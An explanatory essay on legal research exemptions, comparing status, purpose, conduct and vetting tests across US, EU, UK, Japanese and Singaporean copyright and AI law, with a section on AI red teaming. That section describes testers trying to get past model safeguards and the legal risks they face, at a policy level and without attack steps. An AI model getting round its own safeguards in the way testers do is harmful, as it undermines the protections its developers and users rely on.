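# Should legal exemptions for research depend on who the researcher is?

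## What a research exemption is and how a law decides who gets it

A research exemption is a rule that frees research from a legal duty or ban that would otherwise apply. Such rules exist in copyright law, in the law on access to computers, in data protection and, more recently, in the regulation of artificial intelligence. They differ in whom they cover. Suppose four researchers run the same program, which downloads a million photographs from the web to study how often pictures of doctors show women. The first is a university, the second is a nonprofit using money from a company that sells AI models, the third is the company itself, and the fourth is a hobbyist working at home. All four end up with the same files, and each has copied a million pieces of other people's work without asking. Lawmakers have to decide which of them an exemption should cover.

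Copying creates the legal problem. Anyone may look at a photograph on a public web page, but software cannot analyze a million of them without first storing them, and the right to make copies belongs to the copyright holder. Lawyers use the term text and data mining (TDM) for automated analysis of text, images or other data to find patterns. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, points out that many steps in building an AI model, from scraping the web to the final rounds of training, also involve copies that copyright covers. He adds that most lawyers now treat such training as mining under EU law, though some still dispute it. In one such case, a photographer sued the German nonprofit LAION over one picture in a dataset for AI training.

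### The parts of an exemption

An exemption has five parts: an act the law otherwise forbids, the person it excuses, the purpose of the work, the conditions on conduct, and the limits on how the person may use the results. Two American exemptions are useful to compare because both lift the same ban. Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) excuses scholars who break those locks to mine films or e-books for data, and people who break them to look for security flaws.

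| Part | Mining of films | Good-faith security research |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Bypassing the lock on a DVD, Blu-ray disc or download | Bypassing the lock on a computer program |
| Person | A researcher affiliated with a nonprofit college or university, or a student or IT employee working at that researcher's direction | Anyone |
| Purpose | Solely mining, for scholarly research and teaching | Solely testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw |
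| Conduct | The institution owns the copies or holds a license with no time limit, and keeps them secure; researchers view the films only for the research | The researcher uses a lawfully acquired device, or has the system owner's permission, and works in an environment designed to avoid harm |
| Results | Researchers at other nonprofit institutions may log in to the collection but may not take a copy | The researcher uses the findings mainly to promote security or safety, and not in a way that helps copyright infringement |

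The two rules differ most in who qualifies. The mining rule requires the researcher's institution to admit high school graduates, have legal authority to teach them, award a bachelor's degree or offer at least two years of study toward one, be public or nonprofit, and be accredited. Think tanks and museums don't meet that definition. The security rule doesn't define the researcher.

The mining rule restricts what happens to the copied films but sets no separate condition on the statistics that a scholar publishes about them. According to Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a university may give researchers elsewhere access to its collection but may not transfer the collection for them to use locally. The revised rule helps researchers at poorer institutions, who can now log in to a collection even if their own university does not own the films.

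### Four ways of deciding who qualifies

A status test makes an exemption depend on who the researcher is or what kind of institution they belong to. The American mining rule has one, and so does Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which covers heritage institutions and research organisations. A "research organisation" is roughly a university or other research body that is nonprofit or serves a recognized public interest, and that gives no controlling company preferential access to its results.

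A purpose test grants an exemption based on what the work is for, regardless of who does it. For instance, the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Company and university laboratories can both meet that condition.

A conduct test makes an exemption depend on how researchers work, such as whether they avoid harm and report flaws responsibly, regardless of their employer or degree. The drawback for researchers is that a court or prosecutor may not judge their conduct until the work is over.

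In vetting, a regulator or another body approves researchers, auditors or projects case by case, usually before the work starts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites a broadly similar arrangement, in which the University of Michigan served as the trusted intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data.

Real laws mix these. Under the American mining rule, a researcher has to pass a status test and a purpose test and meet a list of conduct conditions. The EU directive differs in having a fallback, Article 4, which lets anyone, including companies, mine works they have lawful access to unless the rights holder has opted out. Quintais explains that opt-outs have no effect on research organisations that mine for science under Article 3. So status in the EU determines whether a researcher must honor a photographer's opt-out, not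 whether they may mine at all. With the million photographs, the university could ignore opt-outs, the company and the hobbyist would have to honor them, and the nonprofit's position would depend largely on how much control its funder has.

### Exemptions, safe harbors and rights of access

An exemption changes what is lawful. Someone it covers has not broken the law in question, so nobody can win a case against them under it.

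A safe harbor is a promise or rule that protects people who meet stated conditions from lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of their accounts. When a company or prosecutor offers one, the act may still be unlawful, and the researcher relies on their promise not to pursue it. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two such promises. Under the legal one, a company would not sue good-faith researchers, would treat their testing as authorized, and would waive any conflicting terms of service. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing, and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake.

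These promises bind only the party that makes them. A company can give up its own civil claims but cannot stop a prosecutor. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. A company can also reserve the final decision on what good faith means, as Meta and Anthropic both did when Longpre and colleagues reviewed company policies in March 2024. Their paper treats removing that discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, which seems right, because a promise gives researchers little protection if the company alone interprets it.

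A right of access requires someone to hand over data or open up a system. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, the largest online platforms must give certain data to researchers whom a regulator has vetted. Exemptions and safe harbors do not create this duty. If the million photographs are behind a paywall, a copyright exemption does not entitle the researcher to get past it, and both EU mining exceptions apply only if the researcher already has lawful access. Similarly, an AI company could promise never to sue its testers and still refuse to show them a model's internal workings.

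An exemption from copyright does not necessarily release a researcher from a contract with the supplier of the material. Authors Alliance complains that American publishers use their license agreements with university libraries to take away rights that scholars would otherwise have under fair use, the general defense in US copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. Copyright law may therefore allow a scholar to copy a journal archive even when doing so breaches the library's license.

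### Why testing an AI system can break the rules

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will produce hate speech has to try to make it do so, which the developer's usage policy often forbids. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many common kinds of safety research, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A breach allows the company to close the account or go to court. The researchers knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public interest research. In the one case they describe in detail, the image company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its system reproduced existing works, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. This evidence comes from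 the experience of the researchers and their colleagues, and they admit that it misses everyone who was too worried to begin. It also dates from early 2024, and OpenAI had already widened its safe harbor after reading a draft.

Researchers may also face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. It allows civil suits against people who enter a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have, and many violations are also crimes. Whether a cleverly worded prompt counts as unauthorized access is a hard legal question, but the risk of an accusation is real. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times's copyright suit, it alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

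Under Section 1201, getting around a login system or a safety filter could be illegal even if the tester copies nothing, provided the system or filter counts as a digital lock on copyrighted software. Researchers petitioned for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, meaning tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. According to the Federal Register, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these petitions, thought that Section 1201 would not apply to most of this work but might cover some prompts, and it supported an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommended against one. She accepted that the research mattered but thought that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, and that lifting the ban on breaking locks would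 therefore not have helped. The Librarian of Congress followed her advice in October 2024.

The security exemption leaves much the same gap. It covers only Section 1201, and it includes a warning that a researcher who qualifies may still face liability under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### How the United States grants exemptions from Section 1201

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into Section 1201, including ones for encryption research and for nonprofit libraries and schools. For everything else, it set up a procedure in which the Librarian of Congress decides every three years, on the Register's recommendation, whether to grant exemptions that last three years. The Librarian can exempt only the act of bypassing a lock, not supplying the tools to do it.

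The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current rulemaking, sets out the steps for seeking a new exemption. The applicant files a short petition describing the works, the devices or services that hold them, the purpose, the types of users and the barriers they face. The Office groups the petitions into classes and invites three rounds of written comment, in which supporters present their full case, opponents respond, and supporters reply. The Office then holds hearings, the Register of Copyrights makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress issues the rule.

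Supporters of an exemption have to show that the ban is hurting people's ability to make noninfringing uses of works, or probably will in the next three years. The Register also weighs the effect on research, teaching and criticism against the effect on the market for the works. The statute refers to classes of works, not classes of people. Eligibility can still depend on a researcher's status because the Office interprets the statute as allowing a class to be narrowed by "use or user" to limit the harm an exemption might do.

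Renewing an exemption is much easier than getting a new one. Petitioners normally need only one or two paragraphs and a sworn declaration, and opponents can block the quick route only with evidence of new legal or factual developments. But the quick route renews an exemption exactly as it stands. Anyone who wants to extend it to a new group of people has to file a new petition and build a full record, so a status test, once adopted, tends to stay. In 2023 petitioners asked the Office to extend an exemption for film clips in online courses to for-profit and unaccredited teaching bodies. The Register refused in 2024 because the record did not support the change. Because the petitioners had the burden of proof, she could refuse without finding that for-profit teachers would misuse the clips.

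The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists 27 of these exemptions. Only eight, including both for text and data mining, are limited to schools, universities, libraries and similar bodies, or to people who work or study in them. Most of the others depend on what the person is doing, such as repairing a tractor or unlocking a phone.

In the current round, the tenth, the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. That exemption met meaningful opposition and now needs a full record. The library association ARL (2026) says text and data mining is among the renewals. Ten classes of new, expanded or contested exemptions are open for argument. Supporters' comments are due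 on December 7, 2026 and the last replies on March 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Who holds which view

EU legislators and the US Copyright Office both use status tests for scientific mining, and Authors Alliance counts more than forty countries that reserve mining rights for research institutions. American publishers, film studios and record companies want strict limits, and in 2024 they opposed even letting universities share mining collections with each other. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), from the nonprofit behind the widely used open licenses, calls for a broad EU research exception with no commercial restriction, so that public bodies and companies can work together, which is close to a pure purpose test. Longpre and colleagues favor a conduct test for protection from lawsuits, borrowing from an earlier proposal for social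 media research based on the conditions of access rather than the researcher's identity. To protect accounts, however, they would accept advance review by universities or nonprofits, which is a form of vetting. EU legislators also chose vetting when they opened platform data to researchers, so they use different tests depending on what the researcher wants to do.

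## The case for limiting exemptions to universities and nonprofits

Legislators often base exemptions for data mining on the researcher's status, partly because status is easier to check than purpose. A publisher or judge can find out in a few minutes whether a university is accredited and nonprofit. Finding out what someone intends to do with a million photographs takes much longer, and the intention may change once the copies exist.

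### Why the institution might matter

Under a status test, researchers can know whether they are eligible for an exemption before they start. A literature professor might want to copy five thousand novels to study how writers describe cities. If she relies on fair use, a judge will weigh factors such as the purpose of her copying and its effect on the market for the novels, but only after someone has sued her. If the law exempts researchers at nonprofit universities, she knows from the start that she is eligible and can concentrate on meeting the other conditions.

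Institutions are also easier to hold to those conditions than individuals are. A hobbyist can promise to encrypt the files on a home computer, but a publisher has no practical way to check. A university has security staff, a legal office that answers letters, and enough money to be worth suing. The record so far is good. In late 2024 Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, knew of no reported security breach in any collection that researchers had built under the American mining exemption. The group isn't neutral, since it had petitioned for the exemption, and the exemption was only three years old. But the trade associations that fought to restrict the exemption had good reason to point out any breach they knew of.

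Supporters can add that universities have ethics boards and duties to the public, so someone other than the researcher has a say in the research. This argument is weaker than it sounds for text and data mining, because American ethics boards review research on human subjects, which usually does not include projects such as counting words in published novels. Neither the EU's exception for scientific mining nor the American exemption requires a board's approval. The argument is stronger when the material is about people, as with photographs of faces. Companies also fund much academic research, so a university's name does not by itself show that the research is independent.

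Probably the best argument for the limit is that it protects the market for copyrighted works. Suppose a publisher sells licenses to mine its books, and its richest potential customers are AI companies. An exemption for universities would cost the publisher, at most, the academic part of that market. An exemption for anyone doing research could also cost it the AI companies' business, since they do research too. EU legislators reasoned similarly in recital 17 of the 2019 copyright directive (recitals introduce and explain a directive's articles). Because only bodies that carry out scientific research could use the exception, they expected it to do rights holders minimal harm and concluded that member states should not require compensation.

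According to Authors Alliance, the US Register of Copyrights gave considerable weight in 2024 to the lack of a workable market for text and data mining licenses. The group worries that a use that is fair today might stop being fair once a publisher offers an adequate license. If the Register does reason that way, an exemption for academics is much easier to defend than one that includes AI companies. American law doesn't strictly require this distinction, however. In the same proceeding, the Register noted that a use's commercial character does not settle whether it is fair and must be weighed against the use's purpose. Limiting the exemption to nonprofits reduces the risk to rights holders but also excludes some uses a court might have found lawful.

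Another reason to treat companies and universities differently is how much they can afford to pay. A rights holder who refuses free mining will usually allow it for a price, which a large AI company can pay and an English department probably can't. Exempting both would save the company more, because it has the computers and engineers to use far more material. Exempting only the university lets academics mine for free what companies have to pay for. This offsets only part of the companies' advantage, since academics would still have to pay for the computing power needed to train a large model.

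### Who supports it

EU legislators wrote a status test into the directive, and the US Copyright Office has recommended one for mining in two successive rulemakings. The Office's support is qualified, however. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register wrote that her refusals were not judgments about whether an activity was worthwhile, and she suggested that Congress could address some of the remaining problems through permanent exemptions. Her refusal to extend an exemption beyond nonprofits therefore does not show that she thinks nonprofits make better researchers.

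Publishers and studios seem to accept a narrow exemption but resist each step that would make it more useful. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Recommends Renewal of the Existing Text Data Mining Exemptions* (2023) records that nobody opposed renewing the exemption for e-books and other electronic texts that year. The lack of opposition doesn't mean that rights holders agreed with the exemption, and a year later Authors Alliance complained that many large trade associations wanted the mining exemptions greatly limited or canceled.

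The researchers' own advocates are not committed to the status test either. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024), a report for Authors Alliance, discusses the university requirement first in its chapter on improving the exemption. Authors Alliance defends the exemption as the best available, but that doesn't mean it believes only universities should have one.

### The EU's two exceptions and the opt-out

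Every member state must adopt both of the directive's mining exceptions. Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. They may mine works to which they have lawful access, including through a subscription or because the work is freely available on the web. They must store the copies securely but may keep them for research, including to verify their results later. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict this exception unenforceable. A publisher that sells a journal subscription to a French university therefore can't forbid mining in the contract, whereas American publishers regularly do so.

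Article 4, which covers everyone else, is less generous. A miner may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, a contract can exclude the exception, and the rights holder can opt out. Quintais explains that for works on the public web, the rights holder has to make the opt-out machine-readable, for instance in a file's metadata or a website's terms and conditions.

In the EU, a photographer who puts a reservation on her site can charge companies for permission to mine her pictures. Article 3 exempts academics from having to buy that permission, so the EU protects the licensing market while keeping research free.

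The opt-out has not worked smoothly. In its October 2026 points for a European Commission consultation, Creative Commons complained that there was no agreed standard, that existing tools such as robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated crawlers may fetch, were not respected, and that miners find it hard to determine a work's copyright status and comply with reservations. It wants a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Creative Commons favors a much broader research exception, but its complaint also helps explain why Article 3 is valuable. A doctoral student with a million photographs would struggle to check every page for reservations without an agreed format, and under Article 3 she does not have to.

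The same status matters under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Quintais concludes that a body covered by Article 3 is exempt from most of these copyright duties. A group that only publishes datasets would not have them anyway, because they apply only to model providers. The AI Act's duties may still apply if a research organisation later puts a scientific model on the market, or if someone fine-tunes the model and sells the result. Quintais thinks such cases need individual assessment.

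### Who counts as a research organisation

Article 2(1) of the directive defines a research organisation by the type of body, its main goal, its finances or public mission, and its relationship with any company that controls it. A body must meet all four criteria.

The definition excludes few types of organisation. It covers universities and their libraries, research institutes and "any other entity", and recital 12 mentions hospitals that carry out research. The legal form doesn't matter, so an association or a foundation can qualify. A hobbyist working alone is less likely to qualify, because a private individual is hard to describe as an organisation.

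An organization's main goal must be scientific research, or education that also involves scientific research. This includes research in the humanities as well as the natural sciences. The requirement applies to the whole organization, not only to the project. A newspaper may have a small team that does excellent statistical work, but the newspaper's main goal is to publish news. The same team would have a much better chance of qualifying at a journalism school.

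A body can meet the financial condition in two ways. One is to operate without profit or reinvest all its profits in its scientific research. The other is to pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. Quintais lists public funding, national laws and public contracts as signs of such a mission. A body that earns money can therefore qualify, but a company laboratory whose profits go to shareholders could do so only if a member state recognized its mission.

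The last part of the definition deals with capture, where a company benefits from an exemption written for someone else. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. Recital 12 gives the example of a company that has control as a shareholder or member. An institute controlled by a company can still qualify if the company sees the results when everyone else does. On the wording of the definition, an institute may also keep its status if it gives early results to a company that has no control over it. A sponsor that pays for half of an institute's work and reads its findings a month before publication is therefore a problem only if the money, or something else, gives it decisive influence.

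According to Recital 11, the definition leaves this much room because EU research policy encourages universities to work with the private sector, and legislators did not want the exception to penalize those that did. A research organisation may have a private partner carry out the mining and may use the partner's technology. For example, a university hospital that wants to mine 200,000 medical articles can have a software company run the analysis and still rely on Article 3. If the company wants to mine the same articles for its own product, it needs Article 4 or a license. The two uses are harder to separate when a nonprofit publishes a dataset that companies then use, as in the German litigation over LAION.

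The nonprofit with the million photographs meets the financial condition if it pays no profits to anyone. Someone must also establish that its main goal is research and not, say, campaigning. Taking the company's money does not in itself disqualify it. But if the company appoints most of the board and receives the dataset before anyone else, the nonprofit loses its status and has to honor photographers' opt-outs.

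Answering these questions takes more than a few minutes. Quintais calls the definition complex and warns that national versions may diverge, because each member state writes the directive into its own law. He wants the term to have a single EU-wide meaning and thinks the EU's Court of Justice may have to supply it. Status is therefore easy to check for an ordinary public university, but much less so for a nonprofit with a corporate sponsor, where a rights holder might have to read the nonprofit's statutes and funding agreement.

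The rules may also change. Knowledge Rights 21's *KR21 Pulse Survey* (2026), a questionnaire from a library and research access group, notes that the Commission has begun work on a review of how well the directive works. Creative Commons wants the review to clarify that researchers may share the datasets they mined, so that others can reproduce their results. Article 3 gives a right to copy, but sharing a dataset with the public is a separate act under copyright law. Rights holders have reason to resist, since the companies that Article 3 leaves out could also download any public dataset.

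### The American mining exemption

The American exemption avoids most of these difficulties by covering only accredited nonprofit colleges and universities. Independent research institutes don't qualify, so nobody has to determine who exercises decisive influence over them.

The exemption dates from 2021 and has two parallel rules, one for films and other audiovisual works and one for literary works distributed electronically, such as e-books. The literary rule excludes compilations that are licensed for mining, so a university can't use it to avoid paying for a ready-made archive that a publisher sells for this purpose. The rule therefore protects the licensing market directly, as well as by limiting who qualifies.

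In their August 2026 *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance, which represents two large library associations, said that universities can't simply buy such archives because the licensed products don't cover the full range of texts researchers need. They added that scanning printed books and converting the images to text is still an inadequate substitute. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago and Dartmouth are among those relying on the exemption or asking how to use it, and smaller institutions such as Haverford and Hofstra have shown interest.

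The 2021 version let universities share a collection with outsiders only for collaboration. According to Authors Alliance, the Copyright Office took this to mean work on the project the collection was built for. A historian with a new question about another university's collection of novels would have had to assemble the novels again. The 2024 revision allowed her to log in to the existing collection over a secure connection. It also made clear that researchers may view and annotate the works as part of their research.

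In return, the revised rule lets rights holders' trade associations ask universities about their security measures on behalf of members, if the associations reasonably believe that a collection contains the members' works. During the rulemaking, trade associations had sent demands to digital humanities researchers and given them two weeks to reply. The Register considered the deadline unreasonable, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration described the "timing, targeting, and tenor" of the requests as disturbing. An identifiable institution makes a research exemption easier to supervise, but it also makes it easier for opponents to send such demands.

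AI has made the exemption more valuable. In 2024 the Office agreed that scholars could use AI tools, including generative ones, in their mining, but it did not address compiling data to train generative models. The October 2026 notice goes further. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, quotes the Office's reply to the Association of American Publishers, which says that the exemption permits researchers to break locks to compile training datasets for AI models, as the publishers themselves acknowledged. All the usual conditions still apply. A university researcher can thus break the lock on an e-book to build a scholarly training set, while a company has no such exemption. The status test therefore matters much more than it did when mining mostly meant counting words.

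The Register intends to recommend renewing both mining rules as they stand, and ARL reports that she acknowledged the limitations of licenses. An expansion looks unlikely in this round. The ten proposed classes combine 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. Gayed's partial list covers captioning, disc playback, software on smart TVs, video games and repair, but not mining. A request to extend the mining rules could be missing from his list, but Authors Alliance and the libraries petitioned to renew the literary rule without changes. Without an expansion, researchers at think tanks and independent institutes would remain outside the exemption until at least October 2030.

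### Atkinson's narrower exemption

Neither the EU nor the American approach does much to control what happens after a nonprofit trains and publishes an AI model. David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, would make what happens afterward part of the test for an exemption. Until January 2025, he was in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes AI models and their training data. He disputes the belief that developers who give their models away deserve gentler treatment than those who sell access.

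Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, accepts that openness helps science by letting researchers repeat experiments on a model that doesn't change, check whether test questions were in the training data, and study the model's internal workings. But he denies that these benefits excuse copyright infringement, breaches of privacy or broken contracts. He also finds little empirical evidence that open generative models benefit society more than closed ones. The shortage of evidence matters because Atkinson, like the Copyright Office, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the exemption, though it doesn't show that the benefits of open models are small.

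He proposes a safe harbor for genuine, non-commercial research with four conditions. The developer must be a nonprofit, and research must be its primary purpose. It must release its work on non-commercial, share-alike terms, so anyone who builds on the work has to pass it on under the same terms. It may give access only to verified researchers.

The nonprofit condition would stop a company like Meta from claiming the research exemption for models that also serve its business. It would also exclude some committed supporters of openness. Atkinson himself places Hugging Face, a company that publishes models and large datasets, in the "mostly open" camp along with Ai2. But Hugging Face is for-profit, so the exemption would not cover its datasets even when academics are the main users.

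Requiring research to be the primary purpose helps exclude organizations that are nonprofits on paper but mainly supply products or training material. It resembles the main-goal requirement in the EU definition and has the same drawback. A nonprofit that builds an open chatbot for schools may do serious research but would have trouble showing that research is its primary purpose.

The license terms are meant to prevent what critics call data laundering, the commercial use of data that a university or nonprofit collected under research privileges. If a nonprofit copies a million photographs without payment and a company then trains a product on them, the photographers have in effect subsidized the company. A non-commercial license forbids that use, and the share-alike term stops an intermediary from removing the restriction. The terms also have considerable drawbacks. Start-ups could not build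 on the work, and the release would no longer be open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow licenses to exclude a field of use such as business. The terms would also be difficult to enforce, because a company that trains a model in private leaves little evidence. If a court decides that the training was fair use, the company may not have needed the copyright license at all.

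Restricting access to verified researchers would prevent more harm than the other conditions, but it would also limit open release more. Once a developer posts a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. Atkinson lists disinformation, nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the resulting uses. Verification keeps the model away from most people who would misuse it. It also helps enforce the license, since a company can't easily train on files it never receives. But open release usually means that anyone can download the model without asking. Under this condition, students, journalists and unaffiliated programmers would have to show that they are researchers, and someone would have to check. The proposal would thus apply a status test to developers and also vet users.

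Developers who do not meet the conditions could still publish openly. Atkinson would hold them to the same standards as the makers of proprietary systems, so they would have to get permission for the material they use, choose material that needs none, or rely on a general defense such as fair use. A nonprofit like Ai2 would then face an awkward choice between offering its models to everyone with the same legal risks as a company, and taking the exemption but giving up the open release that distinguishes it from a company.

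## The case for judging the purpose of the research

Under Atkinson's proposal, Ai2 and Meta could train identical models on the same photographs to answer the same scientific question, and only Ai2 could qualify for the exemption. Supporters of a purpose test think the law should treat the two alike. They argue that if society excuses the copying because it wants the knowledge, it should not matter whose employees produce that knowledge.

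### Why the same work might deserve the same treatment

Companies produce a good deal of basic knowledge. Physicists at Bell Labs, which belonged to a telephone company, built the first transistor. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. An exemption limited to universities and nonprofits would exclude both groups, no matter how openly they published.

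Universities also do commercial work, such as patenting inventions, starting companies and doing research for paying sponsors. Stanford owned the patent on Google's original search method and earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the shares it received in exchange for a license. In the patent case *Madey v. Duke* (2002), a US appeals court held that even a nonprofit university's research can further its business. A status test can therefore favor a university laboratory that is developing a product over a company laboratory that is studying a disease.

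Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argues that lawmakers should define research "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", whether academics, public bodies or companies do it (quoted in Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*).

A purpose test can also protect the market for copyrighted works, which is one argument made for a status test. Publishers mostly fear that AI companies will build products from their books without paying. A purpose test can exclude product development while letting the same companies do research, such as studying whether their image models show enough women as doctors. This protection is incomplete, because some publishers also earn money from company researchers and would lose income if company laboratories could copy for free, even if no product resulted.

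### The AI industry's argument

The technology industry wants more than equal treatment for all researchers. CCIA's *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy paper from a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, argues that anyone should be free to analyze works by computer for any purpose. On this view, copyright gives authors control over their expression, and a program that extracts statistical patterns doesn't use that expression in the way a reader or viewer does.

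The paper also argues that developers can't negotiate work by work over exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of public web data, that start-ups would suffer most from license fees and legal uncertainty, and that developers would move to countries with looser rules. CCIA therefore wants the United States to keep fair use flexible, write mining exceptions into trade agreements, and treat restrictive foreign copyright rules as trade barriers. It accepts voluntary licenses and supports common technical standards for opt-outs.

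The point about start-ups is the most persuasive, since a large company can pay for licenses that would bankrupt a small one. The point about negotiation is weaker, because one organization can license the works of many owners at once. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested Congress consider such a system, even though the White House believes AI training is lawful. Even if free training makes the country more competitive, that doesn't explain why authors should bear the cost.

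### Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States

Four countries let companies or individuals mine works without belonging to a particular kind of institution, but they define the permitted purpose very differently.

| Law | Permitted purpose | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Any use that isn't meant to let people enjoy the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, including data analysis | The use must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests |
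| Singapore, Copyright Act 2021, Section 244 | Computational data analysis, which includes using works to improve a computer program | Lawful access; no other use of the copies; sharing only to verify results or for collaborative research |
| UK, Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, Section 29A | Computational analysis solely for non-commercial research | Lawful access; acknowledgment of the source where practical; no transfer or other use of the copies without permission |
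| US, Copyright Act, Section 107 (fair use) | No fixed list; courts consider the purpose, including whether it is commercial | Courts also weigh the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on its market |

Japan adopted Article 30-4 in 2018. It allows copying for purposes other than enjoying a work, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The idea is that people normally pay for a novel or a photograph to read it or look at it, so a copy that no one reads or looks at does the owner little harm. A company may rely on the article to train a model even if it intends to sell the model. But the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright in Japan, has advised that the article does not apply if the company trains the model to reproduce the expression in particular works, because the purpose then includes enjoyment. The agency gives copying a database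 that its owner sells for data analysis as an example of unreasonable harm. The American mining exemption protects ready-made archives in a similar way, but the Japanese exemption does not depend on who the researcher is.

Singapore's rule lets a company copy works to train a program to recognize images, for instance. Rights holders can't opt out, and no contract can take this right away. The company needs lawful access to the works, and it can't reuse the copies for another purpose or pass them to a customer.

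Neither country's rule is limited to research. A Japanese advertising company could mine photographs to sell more shampoo without claiming that the work was scientific. These laws show that a country can do without a status test. But they aren't evidence that officials or judges can reliably separate research from other commercial activity, because neither rule requires them to.

British courts would have to make that separation. Section 29A, which dates from 2014, covers anyone with lawful access, but only for non-commercial research. The hobbyist with a million photographs qualifies if the study is genuine non-commercial research. The company probably doesn't, because it sells AI models and the study is likely to help it sell them. The university qualifies for its own study but might not if it did the same work under contract for the company. For the nonprofit, a court would have to decide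 whether the funder's commercial aims had become part of the study's purpose. Contract terms can't remove the right, but CCIA lists the UK among the countries with more restrictive or uncertain approaches, presumably because the rule is of little use to its members.

In the United States, a company can rely on fair use too. A commercial use is less likely to qualify, but this matters less when the copying is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or gives the work a different character. The company with the photographs may well win, and the university may lose if its project replaces a dataset that someone sells.

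### How Texaco's scientists lost

*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) is the standard warning to company researchers who rely on fair use. According to the US Copyright Office's summary, the union and 82 other publishers sued the oil company because its employees repeatedly photocopied articles from journals it subscribed to.

Texaco had 400 to 500 research scientists. To avoid the cost of studying them all, Texaco and the publishers suing it agreed to examine one chosen at random, Donald Chickering. The publishers picked eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* that he had copied and kept in his files. A federal appeals court held that this copying was not fair use.

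Texaco's profits counted against it but did not decide the case. The judges accepted that the immediate aim was scientific research and that Texaco did not sell the copies. They gave more weight to the fact that Chickering had mostly filed the articles for later reference, so each copy took the place of another subscription or a paid reprint. Publishers also had a practical way to charge for copying through the Copyright Clearance Center, a nonprofit that collects fees for many journals.

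Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He considered photocopying an ordinary part of scientific work and thought the majority's reasoning about lost fees was circular, because a scientist owes a fee only if the copying is unfair. This is a good objection, and Authors Alliance's worry about mining licenses rests on the same point.

In *Copyright Decision Should Protect Scientific Publishers*, Hoke read the decision as requiring permission fees for photocopying by research scientists in profit-making settings. That is somewhat broader than the ruling, which concerned systematic copying across a large company. The court did not decide what an individual may copy for personal research. The ruling also has little bearing on mining, because Chickering copied articles to read them, which is the use publishers sell them for. In 2015 the same court let Google scan millions of library books to make them searchable,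 although Google is a business too.

### How courts have weighed commercial purpose in AI training

American judges have so far treated a commercial purpose as a disadvantage that a company can overcome. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes two June 2025 decisions that depended heavily on their facts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal district judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not produced enough evidence of harm to their market, and warned that companies might lose similar cases if plaintiffs presented better evidence. Both companies won on training even though they hoped to make a great deal of money.

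Three University of Toronto students founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition. The company built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions were free of copyright, but Ross trained the system partly on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points written by Thomson Reuters editors.

Ross copied indirectly, through a contractor it hired to produce about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant", so the program could learn which passages answered which questions. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. In 2025 a district judge ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. The law firm FKKS called this an abrupt shift, because the same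 judge had previously thought the training might be fair use.

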